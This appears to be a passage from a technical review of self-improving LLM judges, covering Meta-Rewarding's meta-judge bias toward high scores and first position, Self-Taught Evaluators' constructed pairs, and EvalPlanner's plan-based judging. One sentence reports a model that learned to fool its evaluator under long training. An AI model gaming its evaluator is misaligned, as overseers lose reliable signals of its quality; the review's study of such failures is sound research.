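| Judge | Self-chosen pairs, ties removed (Self / Meta) | Pairs chosen by GPT-4 (Self / Meta) | Human rankings (Self / Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.03% | 55.95% | 62.81% |
| After fine-tuning on EFT data | 73.51% | 51.48% | 63.20% |
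| Round 1 | 59.59% / 68.75% | 56.54% / 56.54% | 63.04% / 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 60.00% / 72.34% | 52.67% / 55.05% | 64.14% / 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 72.68% / 76.80% | 55.65% / 58.63% | 60.23% / 63.35% |
| Round 4 | 78.42% / 79.33% | 52.97% / 57.44% | 61.48% / 62.96% |

After two rounds, Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with GPT-4 on 72.34% of self-chosen pairs, compared with 60.00% for the baseline's judge, a 12.34-point difference that Wu and colleagues highlight. But the fine-tuned judge had already agreed with GPT-4 on 73.51% of pairs before either loop began. Training on judgments did not make the judge better than it was at the start, but it seems to have prevented a loss that training on answers alone caused.

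Both judges then improved in rounds 3 and 4, when neither run included any pairs of judgments. The judge that never trained on such pairs ended up level with the one that did. They finished 0.91 points apart, and each figure would have a standard error of about three points even with 200 untied pairs.

Each judge in this test selects its own pairs, so the percentages are not based on the same comparisons. A judge that can spot one very bad answer in seven gets an easy comparison, even if it cannot rank the other six. That skill is still useful in the loop, which also relies on extremes. A judge could also score well by favoring longer answers, as GPT-4 does.

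The pairs chosen by GPT-4 are the same for every judge, and progress on them is small. Meta-Rewarding's final judge scores 1.49 points above the original model, or about two and a half pairs out of 170 when a tie counts as half. Each judge's score has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The final judge is barely distinguishable from guessing, which would score 50%. Meta-Rewarding leads the baseline by 4.47 points at the end, but chance could produce that gap too.

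Agreement with human rankings dropped to 57.73% in round 1, when the judge was also training on judgments. It peaked at 66.64% in round 2, then fell to 62.96%, almost exactly the original model's level. The 580 responses form roughly 600 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 2 points if the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same prompt share responses, so the true error is larger, perhaps 2.5 to 3 points. The peak is only 3.8 points above the original model, so it may be partly luck. Steady improvement of the judge by the meta-judge would not by itself explain these rises and falls.

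In the July 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that the improvement on human rankings was not sustained, probably because the model's own answers had drifted from the human-written ones. They also listed as a limitation that the judge improved little on answers from other sources. The 2025 conference version omits both remarks.

Fine-tuning on EFT data raised agreement with humans by only 0.39 points in Meta-Rewarding, compared with 13.6 points for the same data in Self-Rewarding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct may already have had most of the judging ability the data could provide, or the very low learning rate may have limited what it learned.

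### Whether better judging led to better answers

The judge from each round provides the labels for the next, so the round-by-round figures give a rough check of whether a more accurate judge produces a better actor.

After round 2, Meta-Rewarding's judge had its largest lead on self-chosen pairs, and it also led on the other two tests. This judge then labelled the answers for round 3, but Meta-Rewarding's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 2.79 points in that round, less than the baseline's 4.49. After round 3, the judge's lead on self-chosen pairs had shrunk to about 4 points. In round 4, Meta-Rewarding's win rate rose by 3.99 points and the baseline's by 0.62.

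If label quality were the main cause, Meta-Rewarding should have had its largest advantage in round 3. Four rounds are too few to rule the idea out, and the two runs differed in other settings that could have hidden an effect. These tests may also miss the aspect of judging that matters for training. Still, the paper's figures do not show that answers improved faster when judging was better.

### How the meta-judge went wrong

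Wu and colleagues recorded which judgments the meta-judge preferred in the two rounds of judge training:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| Chose the judgment shown first, when the scores were equal | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| Chose the judgment shown first, when the scores differed | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| Chose the judgment shown first, overall | 43.92% | 68.11% |

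By round 2, the meta-judge almost always chose the judgment with the higher score. When the scores were equal, as in roughly four in ten comparisons, it usually chose the one presented first. Most of its choices were therefore predictable from the scores and the order, without reading the reasoning.

Comparing each pair of judgments in both orders turns most comparisons between judgments that awarded the same score into splits, which only pull their Elo scores together. The ranking then depends mainly on pairs that awarded different scores, where the judgment with the higher score wins, so the Elo fit in effect sorted the judgments by the number of points they awarded.

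The meta-judge sided with the higher score in 98% of disagreements. The higher score is unlikely to have been the more accurate one that often, particularly as the meta-judge had sided with the lower score 37% of the time one round earlier, so this preference may do harm.

The preference for high scores changes the judge through the training pairs. Suppose 11 judgments give an answer six 5s and five 4s. The chosen judgment will probably be a 5 and the rejected one a 4, so DPO makes the judge more likely to award a 5, regardless of the answer's quality. In round 1, a moderate preference for high scores was enough to skew the pairs this way. Because the roles share weights, learning to write generous judgments may also make the model prefer them when it compares two, which would make the next set of pairs more lopsided. The figures fit this account, but nobody has tested it, for instance by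 training only on pairs with equal scores.

Over the two rounds, the judge's mean score on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7. A uniform rise affects the ranking only if answers with different scores reach the maximum of 5 and become tied. For example, adding 0.6 to every score keeps answers averaging 3.8 and 4.2 apart, but answers averaging 4.5 and 4.9 both end up at 5.

The judge partly escaped the ceiling by giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt calls for whole points. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues suggested that these fractions helped it to separate good answers. The test on pairs chosen by GPT-4 offers a way to check. It has one agreement figure that counts ties as half, $A$, and another that leaves them out, $B$. The share of ties $t$ follows from the two:

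$$A = (1-t)\,B + \tfrac{1}{2}t \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{B - A}{B - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

For Meta-Rewarding's final judge, $A$ is 57.44% and $B$ is 59.54%, so it tied on about 22% of the pairs, compared with about 8% for the original model. The baseline's judge also reached 22% after round 2, but its tie rate fell to about 5% by the end, while Meta-Rewarding's held steady. The fractions evidently did not make up for the crowding near the top of the scale. GPT-4 consistently prefers one answer in each of these pairs, so a tie means that the judge cannot tell the two answers apart.

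### How fair the comparison was

Besides the pairs of judgments, the two runs differ in their values of $\rho$ and in their checkpoints. The baseline used $\rho = 0$, which means no length tiers, for the first three rounds and $\rho = 0.1$ in the fourth. Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 from the second round, then 0.4 in the fourth. In round 2, Wu and colleagues kept the baseline's model after one epoch of DPO and Meta-Rewarding's after four.

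They did vary the baseline's length control in round 4:

| Baseline, round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |

Stronger length control shortened the answers considerably but hardly changed the length-controlled win rate. Even the best setting is 3.61 points below Meta-Rewarding, so the choice of $\rho$ in the last round does not explain the gap. A cruder alternative in the preprint, a filter on answers longer than 2,500 characters, lowered the baseline to 32.90%.

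The ablation includes neither a baseline run with $\rho = 0.32$ in rounds 2 and 3 nor one that kept its round 2 checkpoint after four epochs. For the other values of $\rho$ tried with Meta-Rewarding in round 4, the paper gives only the answer lengths, from 2,212 characters at $\rho = 0$ to 2,003 at $\rho = 0.4$, so it is unknown how much $\rho$ affects the win rate. The two runs are most closely matched in round 1, where both used $\rho = 0$ and the same limit on chosen answers, and their checkpoints were one epoch apart. Meta-Rewarding led that round by 0.92 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on Arena-Hard.

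Wu and colleagues also replaced the judge with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model about four times the size of the model being trained. After one round, the length-controlled win rate had fallen from the fine-tuned model's 25.47% to 24.63%. They suspected that Starling scored long answers more highly. The result supports using the model as its own judge, but not training that judge, because the Self-Rewarding baseline also beat the Starling run in round 1.

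The result also doesn't rule out external reward models in general. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), another iterative method applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data and reached 38.77%, within a percentage point of Meta-Rewarding. Meta-Rewarding needed far less outside supervision to get a similar score, which counts in its favor. But the similar scores also suggest that a loop can get about as far without training its judge, if the judge is good enough at the start.

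### Replications and repairs

No other group appears to have published a replication of the full Meta-Rewarding method. The closest work, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), repeats only the baseline, Self-Rewarding. It uses Llama-3.1-8B and compares Self-Rewarding with three other methods, none of which is Meta-Rewarding. Self-Rewarding's best round had a 19.69% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, while the paper's own method reached 29.44%. On Arena-Hard, the paper's method scored 14.6% and Self-Rewarding scored 9.4%.

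That method is based on the view that the pairs cause the stall in Self-Rewarding. As a model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike, so DPO has less to learn from. The method takes the chosen and rejected answers from different stages of training to keep a clear difference in quality between them. Changing the pairs produced a gain of nearly ten points, which weakens the argument that an untrained judge holds the loop back, though both explanations could be true.

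Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) independently tested the meta-judge in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*. They trained only a judge, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one copy to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged the weights. The merged judge wrote ten judgments of each input, and they used DPO to train it on pairs of those judgments, with 5,000 inputs in one round and 500 in the next.

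Meta-Rewarding tried several ways of deciding which judgment in a pair was better. One method chose the judgment whose score matched the correct score in the training data. Another replaced that label with the most common score among the ten judgments. In a third, the model acted as a meta-judge and rated its own judgments from 1 to 5. The two scores must differ by a set margin.

| How the pairs were chosen | RewardBench | Correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench |
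|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| The model's own ratings | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Majority vote, margin of 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Labels, margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Labels, margin of 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks and has scoring criteria written for each question. Pairs based on the model's own ratings changed neither figure. A variant that the paper calls a "rationale-judge", without further explanation, reached 0.71 and 0.51. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model could not serve as a meta-judge because it favoured judgments with higher scores, even though their prompt had told it to rate the reasoning and not be influenced by whether the score was high or low.

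This is the same bias that Wu and colleagues found, but here it appears in a different version of Llama and with ratings instead of pairwise choices. It was also present before any training on meta-judged pairs. A warning in the prompt is apparently not enough to remove it from a model of this size.

The majority vote needs no labels for the DPO stage, yet it improved the judge where the meta-judge did not. The margin may explain some of the difference, since it removes pairs in which two judgments barely disagree. The most successful version relied on labels. Three annotators preferred its reasoning to the fine-tuned judge's in 55% of comparisons. Trivedi and colleagues included only cases where both judges gave the same score. They did not use the improved judge to train an actor, so they did not test whether it leads to better answers.

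Later repairs mostly bring in information from outside the model:

- **More than one meta-judge.** *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) has several language models score each judgment against a rubric, combines their scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and discards judgments below a threshold. On 350 judgments of JudgeBench pairs, this raised the share of correct judgments among those kept. The paper leaves training a judge on the selected judgments to future work.
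- **A reference explanation.** *R-Align* (2026) gives the meta-judge something to check a judgment against. It asks whether the judge's reasoning identifies the points that separate the two answers. Its fidelity score counts a judgment only if the verdict is right and the reasoning passes, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The meta-judge in its evaluations is Gemini 3 Pro, and some of the reference explanations come from human judgments. Others come from a model that has already seen the correct label, and it may have produced a plausible justification instead of the real reason.
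- **Occasional correct answers.** *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model on an evaluator's replies to questions about its outputs. This matched training on true labels fairly closely in tasks with checkable answers, but under long training the model learned to fool the evaluator. Stopping early or adding a small number of true labels reduced the problem.

In mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2 took the further step of training its meta-verifier directly, which Meta-Rewarding never did.

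The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) concludes that adding layers of judges has limited value. The layers tend to share the same biases, and a meta-judge mostly checks judgments for consistency rather than truth. The two Llama experiments support that view for small models that judge themselves. They provide less evidence about a meta-judge that is stronger than the judge or has a reference to work from.

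Wu and colleagues proposed a different repair for the crowded five-point scale, namely scores that cover several aspects of an answer. Rubric-based rewards for open-ended tasks now work in this way. In the version that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, a judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of $K$ criteria written for that query. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,m_k$$

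where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $W$ is the sum of all the positive weights. A negative weight marks a fault. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria but also has the fault earns (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. A judge can no longer lift the whole score with one generous number. It can still be too lenient on each criterion, and a criterion that every answer meets adds nothing to the comparison between them.

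## Self-Taught Evaluators and pairs built to have a known winner (August 2024)

Meta-Rewarding relies on a model to decide which of its own judgments is better, and the Llama models tested in that role tended to prefer the judgment that awarded more points. A month later, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoided that decision by using pairs of answers constructed so that one was meant to be better. A judgment counts as correct if it picks that answer. The team, at Meta, included several people who had worked on Self-Rewarding.

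The loop trains only a judge, and no actor learns from its verdicts. The results are therefore evidence about whether judging can improve without human labels, and only indirectly about whether answers would improve too.

### Building a pair

Suppose a user asks, "Why does bread dough need to rise a second time?" The method turns this into a pair as follows:

1. A language model answers the instruction in the usual way. It explains that shaping the loaf presses out gas, and that the second rise puts it back. This answer is the winner.
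2. The model then reads the instruction and its answer, and a prompt asks it for a modified instruction that is closely related but differs in meaning. It might write, "How can I make bread dough rise faster?"
3. In the same output, the model answers the modified instruction as well as it can, recommending a warm place and a little more yeast. This answer is the loser for the original instruction.
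4. The two answers go to the judge in random order, labelled A and B.

The losing answer discusses bread fluently and accurately but never explains the second rise. A judge that rewards polish or practical detail could easily prefer it, which makes the pair useful for training.

The idea came from work on testing judges. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, had used it to build much of LLMBar, where 319 of the 419 pairs are designed to mislead a judge. For the largest group of these, they matched each instruction with a similar one from the same dataset, then had a weaker model answer the original and a stronger model or a person answer the similar one. They warned that if the two instructions are too close, the answer to the similar one may also be correct for the original, and they checked every pair by hand to remove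 such cases.

Self-Taught Evaluators has no such check. If the modified instruction had been "Why do bakers let dough rise again after shaping it?", both answers would be good and the label would be arbitrary. This happens in the example Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate their training data, where the task is to find the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and get 35%. The judgment rates them equally on accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then prefers A because it uses the term "percentage difference". Training on such a judgment teaches the judge to invent reasons for preferring one of two equally good answers.

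The winner can also contain errors, because nobody checks whether it is right. If the first bread answer gave a false reason for the second rise, it would still be labelled the winner, and the method would discard any judgment that chose the other answer because of that error.

### From pairs to training data

For each pair, the current judge writes 15 judgments, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. In one, it might praise the yeast answer for its clear, practical steps and wrongly choose it. In another, it might notice that this answer is about speed, which the user did not ask about, and correctly choose the explanation. The method discards the incorrect judgments, keeps one of the correct ones at random, and drops the pair if all 15 are incorrect. It then evens out the number of examples in which A and B win, so that the judge cannot gain by favouring one position.

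The kept judgments become ordinary fine-tuning data. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(j_i \mid x_i, y_i^{A}, y_i^{B}\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the instruction, $y_i^{A}$ and $y_i^{B}$ are the two answers in the order shown, and $j_i$ is the judgment, including its reasoning. The loss covers only the judgment, so the model does not learn to write the answers. Unlike DPO, this training makes no use of the rejected judgments.

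Each round fine-tunes the original seed model on judgments from the latest judge, so improvements carry over only through the data. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, because a better judge would produce a correct judgment for more of the pairs.

The filter is more lenient than it may sound. If a judge picks the labelled winner with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that at least one of 15 samples does so is

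$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

At $p = 0.2$, a pair has a 96.5% chance of entering the training set, and even at $p = 0.05$ the chance is 54%. This keeps hard pairs in the data, and since every pair contributes a single judgment, a pair that the judge gets right once in 15 attempts counts as much as one it always gets right. But it also keeps mislabelled pairs. If the supposed loser is really the better answer, and the judge recognises this 80% of the time, the pair still enters the training set in 96.5% of cases, with a judgment that argues for the worse answer. Sampling more judgments per pair makes this more likely.

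The filter also looks only at the verdict, so it can keep judgments that reach the right one through poor reasoning.

### Five rounds on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They used Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to sort the prompts into categories and kept the 20,582 labelled as reasoning, which they expected to be challenging. Mixtral also wrote both answers in each pair and the judgments for the first round. Llama wrote the judgments after that.

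For comparison, they ran the same loop on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 annotations in which people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of the ratings, with a negative weight on verbosity, decided the winner of each pair. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
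|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model, before training | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Round 2 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| Round 3 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| Round 4 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| Round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2 labels, round 1 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
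| Round 3 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Round 4 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 87.0 |

The rise from 75.4 to 88.3 is slightly overstated. The seed's overall score matches the score Lambert and colleagues published, which includes a fifth category of older preference data at half weight. The trained judges' scores are plain averages of the four categories shown. Averaged the same way, the seed scores 76.1, and the gain is about 12.3 points instead of 12.9.

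Of those 12.3 points, 7.9 came in the first round, when the judge learned from Mixtral's judgments. The four rounds in which Llama learned from its own judgments added 4.4. Self-training added less in Self-Rewarding, 3.0 points, although the tests are different.

Most of the gain is in Chat Hard and Safety. The fall in the easy Chat category, from 97.6 to 96.6, amounts to about four of its 358 pairs and could be noise, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may reflect the focus on hard prompts. More surprisingly, the Reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in the third round and ended at 81.0, lower than after the first, even though every training prompt was labelled as reasoning. Each Reasoning pair in RewardBench contains a correct solution or program and one with a mistake. Both answers address the question, so the judge has to find the error.

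Chat Hard is much closer to the training data. Lambert and colleagues report that 226 of its 456 pairs come from the parts of LLMBar in which the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction. The judge gained 25.3 points on Chat Hard, or about 115 pairs, so the whole improvement could have come from pairs built in the same way as the training data. Wang and colleagues report only the total for the category, so their results don't show whether it did.

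The shared way of making the pairs cannot be the full explanation, because the type of question evidently matters too. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a judge on WildChat's coding prompts, and it scored 55.9 on Chat Hard, lower than the seed model. Training on the reasoning prompts raised the score to 70.6.

Safety improved by 22.3 points without any training aimed at it. Training on grade-school mathematics problems, with correct solutions as winners and incorrect ones as losers, also raised Safety, from 69.2 to 79.4, and training on the coding prompts raised it to 85.3. It seems that Llama already had much of this ability and that practice at judging other kinds of answers brought some of it out.

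### Constructed pairs against human labels

After one round, the judge trained on human labels from HelpSteer2 scored higher, at 85.6 against 83.9. The judge trained on constructed pairs scored higher from round 3 and finished 1.3 points ahead. That lead comes from Chat Hard. Over the other three categories, the judge trained on constructed pairs averages 89.7 and the best judge trained on HelpSteer2 averages 91.3, mainly because it is better at Reasoning. The HelpSteer2 judge might well score higher overall on a benchmark with fewer pairs like those in LLMBar.

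The comparison also depends on how one uses the labels. Nvidia had trained a conventional reward model, which outputs a score without any reasoning, from the same Llama model on HelpSteer2, and it scored 88.8. The constructed set also had about twice as many examples, though this is arguably fair, since the appeal of constructed pairs is that a developer can easily produce more of them, including with newer models when old answers become too easy to tell apart.

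Adding human labels to constructed pairs made little difference. A first-round judge scored 85.8 with five constructed examples for every human-labelled one, 84.2 with equal parts, and 85.8 with one constructed example for every two human-labelled ones. These scores follow no pattern, and the best is only 0.2 points above human labels alone. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on HelpSteer2 and had it write the judgments for the constructed pairs. This gave a score of 87.0 after the first round, but 86.6 after the second.

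### Which choices mattered

A simpler way to get a loser is to ask a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. Judges trained on such pairs scored 80.7 after one round, compared with 83.8 for the similar-instruction method. Zeng and colleagues had already found a likely reason. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful, most were either correct or obviously wrong. Labeling a correct answer as the loser is a mistake, and a judge learns little from rejecting an obviously wrong one. For the bread question, a model told to answer badly might claim that the second rise is meant to cool the oven, which a competent judge would reject without training.

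The choice of model to write the data mattered about as much:

| Wrote the answers | Wrote the judgments | RewardBench after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.4 |
| Mixtral | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.0 |

In the middle row, the model teaches itself. It improves on the seed by about 5 points, which is good evidence that the method does not depend on another model. But the main experiment used the setup in the top row, and Wang and colleagues did not run the all-Llama version for five rounds. The main result therefore relied on Mixtral, which sorted the prompts, wrote the pairs and supplied the first judgments, and on the people who wrote the prompts.

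Each row is a single training run, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight. The bottom row's low total comes mostly from an unusually low Safety score of 72.8, compared with 85 or above in the other two rows.

A majority vote over 32 judgments at test time raised the final score from 88.3 to 88.7. As with Meta-Rewarding's repeated scores, sampling the same judge many times corrects few of its mistakes.

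Shuffling the answers and balancing the labels did not remove position bias. The fifth-round judge scored 85.5 on RewardBench when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second. Its overall score of 88.3 is the average of the two.

### Tests based on human preferences

Wang and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with people's. On MT-Bench they counted only the pairs on which people had a preference. On HelpSteer2 they used the validation set and took the answer with the higher total rating as the better one:

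| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2, correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 77.8% | 65.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| Round 2 | 78.7% | 69.5% | 58.8% |
| Round 3 | 78.9% | 70.8% | 61.1% |
| Round 4 | 77.5% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Round 5 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 60.6% |

Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 1.1 points in the first round. It did not rise over the next four rounds, although the RewardBench score rose by 4.4 points. Part of the reason may be that the judge started at 77.8% on MT-Bench, which left little room to improve. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with one another on only about 80% of such comparisons, and GPT-4 scored 79.1% in this test.

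The MT-Bench categories suggest another explanation. Between the seed model and round 5, agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on roleplay and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing. The figures fluctuate between rounds, so no single one is reliable, but one would expect losses on the tasks that depend most on taste if the losing answer in each training pair has missed the question.

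The improvement is clearer on HelpSteer2, at 5.5 points. People rated the answers in this dataset, and none were deliberately made worse, so this is the paper's best evidence that the training carries over to ordinary comparisons.

The last two columns also reveal how often the judge changes its mind when the order changes. Let $a$ be the average accuracy over both orders and $c$ the share of pairs that it judges correctly in both. A pair judged correctly in just one order adds half its weight to $a$ and nothing to $c$, so the share of such pairs is

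$$f = 2(a - c)$$

The share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, $f$, is 2 × (65.5 − 56.5) = 18.0% for the seed and 20.8% for the fifth-round judge. The share that the judge gets wrong in both orders, $1 - c - f$, fell from 25.5% to 18.6%. Training thus corrected many of these errors, but the judge now gets some of those pairs right in only one order, and it was no more consistent than before. Because Wang and colleagues sampled these judgments at a temperature of 0.7, some of the reversals are random rather than caused by the order.

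### Choosing between two relevant answers

A judge in a self-improvement loop compares several answers that the same actor gave to the same instruction, and few of them will answer a different question. One answer about bread may give the right reason for the second rise while another gives a plausible wrong one, and the judge has to identify the right one. Constructed pairs give the judge practice in checking an answer against the instruction and in rejecting a polished answer that doesn't follow it. They give no direct practice in choosing between two relevant answers, except where the winner also happens to be more accurate.

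JudgeBench comes close to the conditions of the loop, because the same model wrote both answers in a pair and only one of them is correct. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a Self-Taught Evaluator on it and on several other tests. Theirs was a later version of the judge, with a score of 90.0 on RewardBench. According to Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, the released model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used repeated rounds of DPO, so the newer Llama is the right baseline:

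| Test | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Self-Taught Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| RM-Bench | 64.9% | 73.6% |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| JudgeBench | 50.3% | 48.3% |

All the scores except those for RewardBench require a correct verdict in both orders, so guessing at random would give about 25%.

On JudgeBench, the trained judge got seven fewer of the 350 pairs right than its seed model did. This difference is too small to show that training did harm, but the judge did not improve on JudgeBench despite gaining six points on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 40.8% on reasoning questions, but fell from 64.3% to 57.1% on mathematics and from 50.0% to 38.1% on coding. The coding drop amounts to five of 42 pairs.

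The base model could be trained to judge better than this. Skywork-Critic, another judge fine-tuned from a 70B Llama 3.1 model, scored 57.1% in the same comparison after training on 80,000 preference pairs. That is four times as much data, which may explain some of its advantage. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap in JudgeBench's own tests, which used a different prompt, with Skywork's judge scoring 57.4% and the untrained Llama 52.3%.

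RM-Bench is the main counterexample. It tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores differences in style, and the Self-Taught Evaluator beat its seed model by 8.7 points. The gain was 7.0 points on the easy subset, 9.8 on the normal one and 9.1 on the hard one, where detailed and well-formatted answers can mislead the judge. The constructed pairs may teach a judge to discount polish, which helps whenever polish is the distraction. JudgeBench has fewer such distractions, and doing well on it mostly requires being able to solve the problem.

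FollowBenchEval falls in between. It has 205 pairs in which one answer meets all the constraints in an instruction, such as a word limit, and the other breaks at least one. Checking constraints is similar to checking whether an answer fits the question, but the 2.4-point gain amounts to only about five pairs.

Zhou and colleagues measured something still closer to what a loop requires. A model wrote ten answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or instruction following, and the judge chose one. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most likely next token. They scored each judge by

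$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where the three terms are the average performance of the judge's choices, of the greedy answers, and of the best answer in each set of ten. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than always taking the greedy answer scores 0. Random choice scored −0.193, because the greedy answer tends to be better than the rest.

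The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 0.095, so its choices captured just under a tenth of the possible gain. Skywork-Critic 70B scored 0.177 and SFR-Judge 70B, trained on 680,000 pairs, scored 0.171. Both lead it by about three points on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues noted that the two answers in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can sometimes pick the better one by its style, and that this is harder when one model wrote all the answers. Their leaderboard does not include the untrained Llama, so we can't tell from it how much of the 0.095 came from training.

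Nobody has reported using this judge in place of the one in Self-Rewarding or Meta-Rewarding. It would need some adaptation, because it compares answers in pairs and those loops score them one at a time. Ranking Meta-Rewarding's seven answers by comparing every pair in both orders would take 42 judgments per prompt, fewer than the 77 that Meta-Rewarding already uses, so the number of judgments is no obstacle. However, Wang and colleagues worked only with 70B models and did not test whether a smaller model could learn to judge this way.

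The pairs stayed in use longer than the judge. Saha and colleagues reused them for EvalPlanner, a judge that plans before it decides, and Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused them for reinforcement learning in *J1*. Both added several thousand pairs from mathematics problems in which the losing response reaches a wrong answer. In tests of correctness, the two judges scored 70.2% and 72.9% at 70B, compared with 65.7% for Llama 3.3. On pairs ranked by users of Chatbot Arena, they scored 65.6% and 66.3%, compared with 65.9% for Llama 3.3.

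## Judges that plan and reason before deciding (2025)

EvalPlanner (Saha et al., January 2025) and J1 (Whitehouse et al., May 2025) train a judge on the same pairs. EvalPlanner improves the judge's reasoning with DPO, while J1 uses reinforcement learning.

### Plan, execution and verdict

Earlier judges mostly worked from a fixed list of criteria, whether the user wanted a poem or a proof. EvalPlanner's judge instead writes its own procedure for each instruction. Its judgment has three parts: an evaluation plan $z$, an execution $e$ that applies the plan to both answers, and a verdict $y$. For an instruction $x$ with answers $a$ and $b$, the probability of a verdict is

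$$p_\theta(y\mid x,a,b)=\sum_{z}\sum_{e} p_\theta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(e\mid z,x,a,b)\;p_\theta(y\mid e,z,x,a,b)$$

The first factor contains the instruction but neither answer, so the plan has to describe what any good answer would do. The sums cover every possible plan and execution, which are too many to compute, so in practice the judge samples one of each.

In the paper's example, a text describes a French pub called The Phoenix, with its price range and location. The user wants only the name and the type of place, in a set format. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price range, while answer B gives only what the user requested. The plan includes a reference answer and three steps: check that the requested attributes are present, compare their values with the text, and look for anything extra. When the judge carries out the plan, it finds the extra attributes in A and chooses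 B.

One weakness in the example is that the plan's reference answer gives the type as "French pub", so when the judge executes the plan, it marks both answers down for "pub", which is arguably just as good. This doesn't affect the verdict because both answers use the same term. If only one had used "French pub", a doubtful detail in the plan could have decided the comparison.

The plan is independent of the answers only in the first batch of training data, for which the model wrote plans from the instruction alone. The finished judge receives the instruction and both answers in one prompt and writes all three parts in a single output, so the plan could be biased toward one of the answers.

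### Learning from failed judgments

The training set has 17,588 pairs built from WildChat prompts, taken directly from Self-Taught Evaluators, and 4,141 from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. For each MATH problem, Mixtral wrote several solutions, and Saha and colleagues paired a correct one with an incorrect one, using the dataset's reference answers to tell them apart. Nobody ranked the solutions, but about a fifth of the training labels depend on those answers, and these are the labels that teach the judge to distinguish a correct answer from a relevant but wrong one.

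The current model writes five plans for each instruction and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in one order and four in the other. This gives 40 chains of plan, execution and verdict. A chain is correct if it picks the labelled winner. Training then has three stages:

1. The seed model learns the format by fine-tuning on one correct chain for each of 5,000 instructions, half from WildChat and half from MATH.
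2. A first round of DPO trains it on correct and incorrect chains for the same 5,000 instructions.
3. The improved judge writes new chains for the remaining 17,000 or so instructions, and a second round of DPO trains on those.

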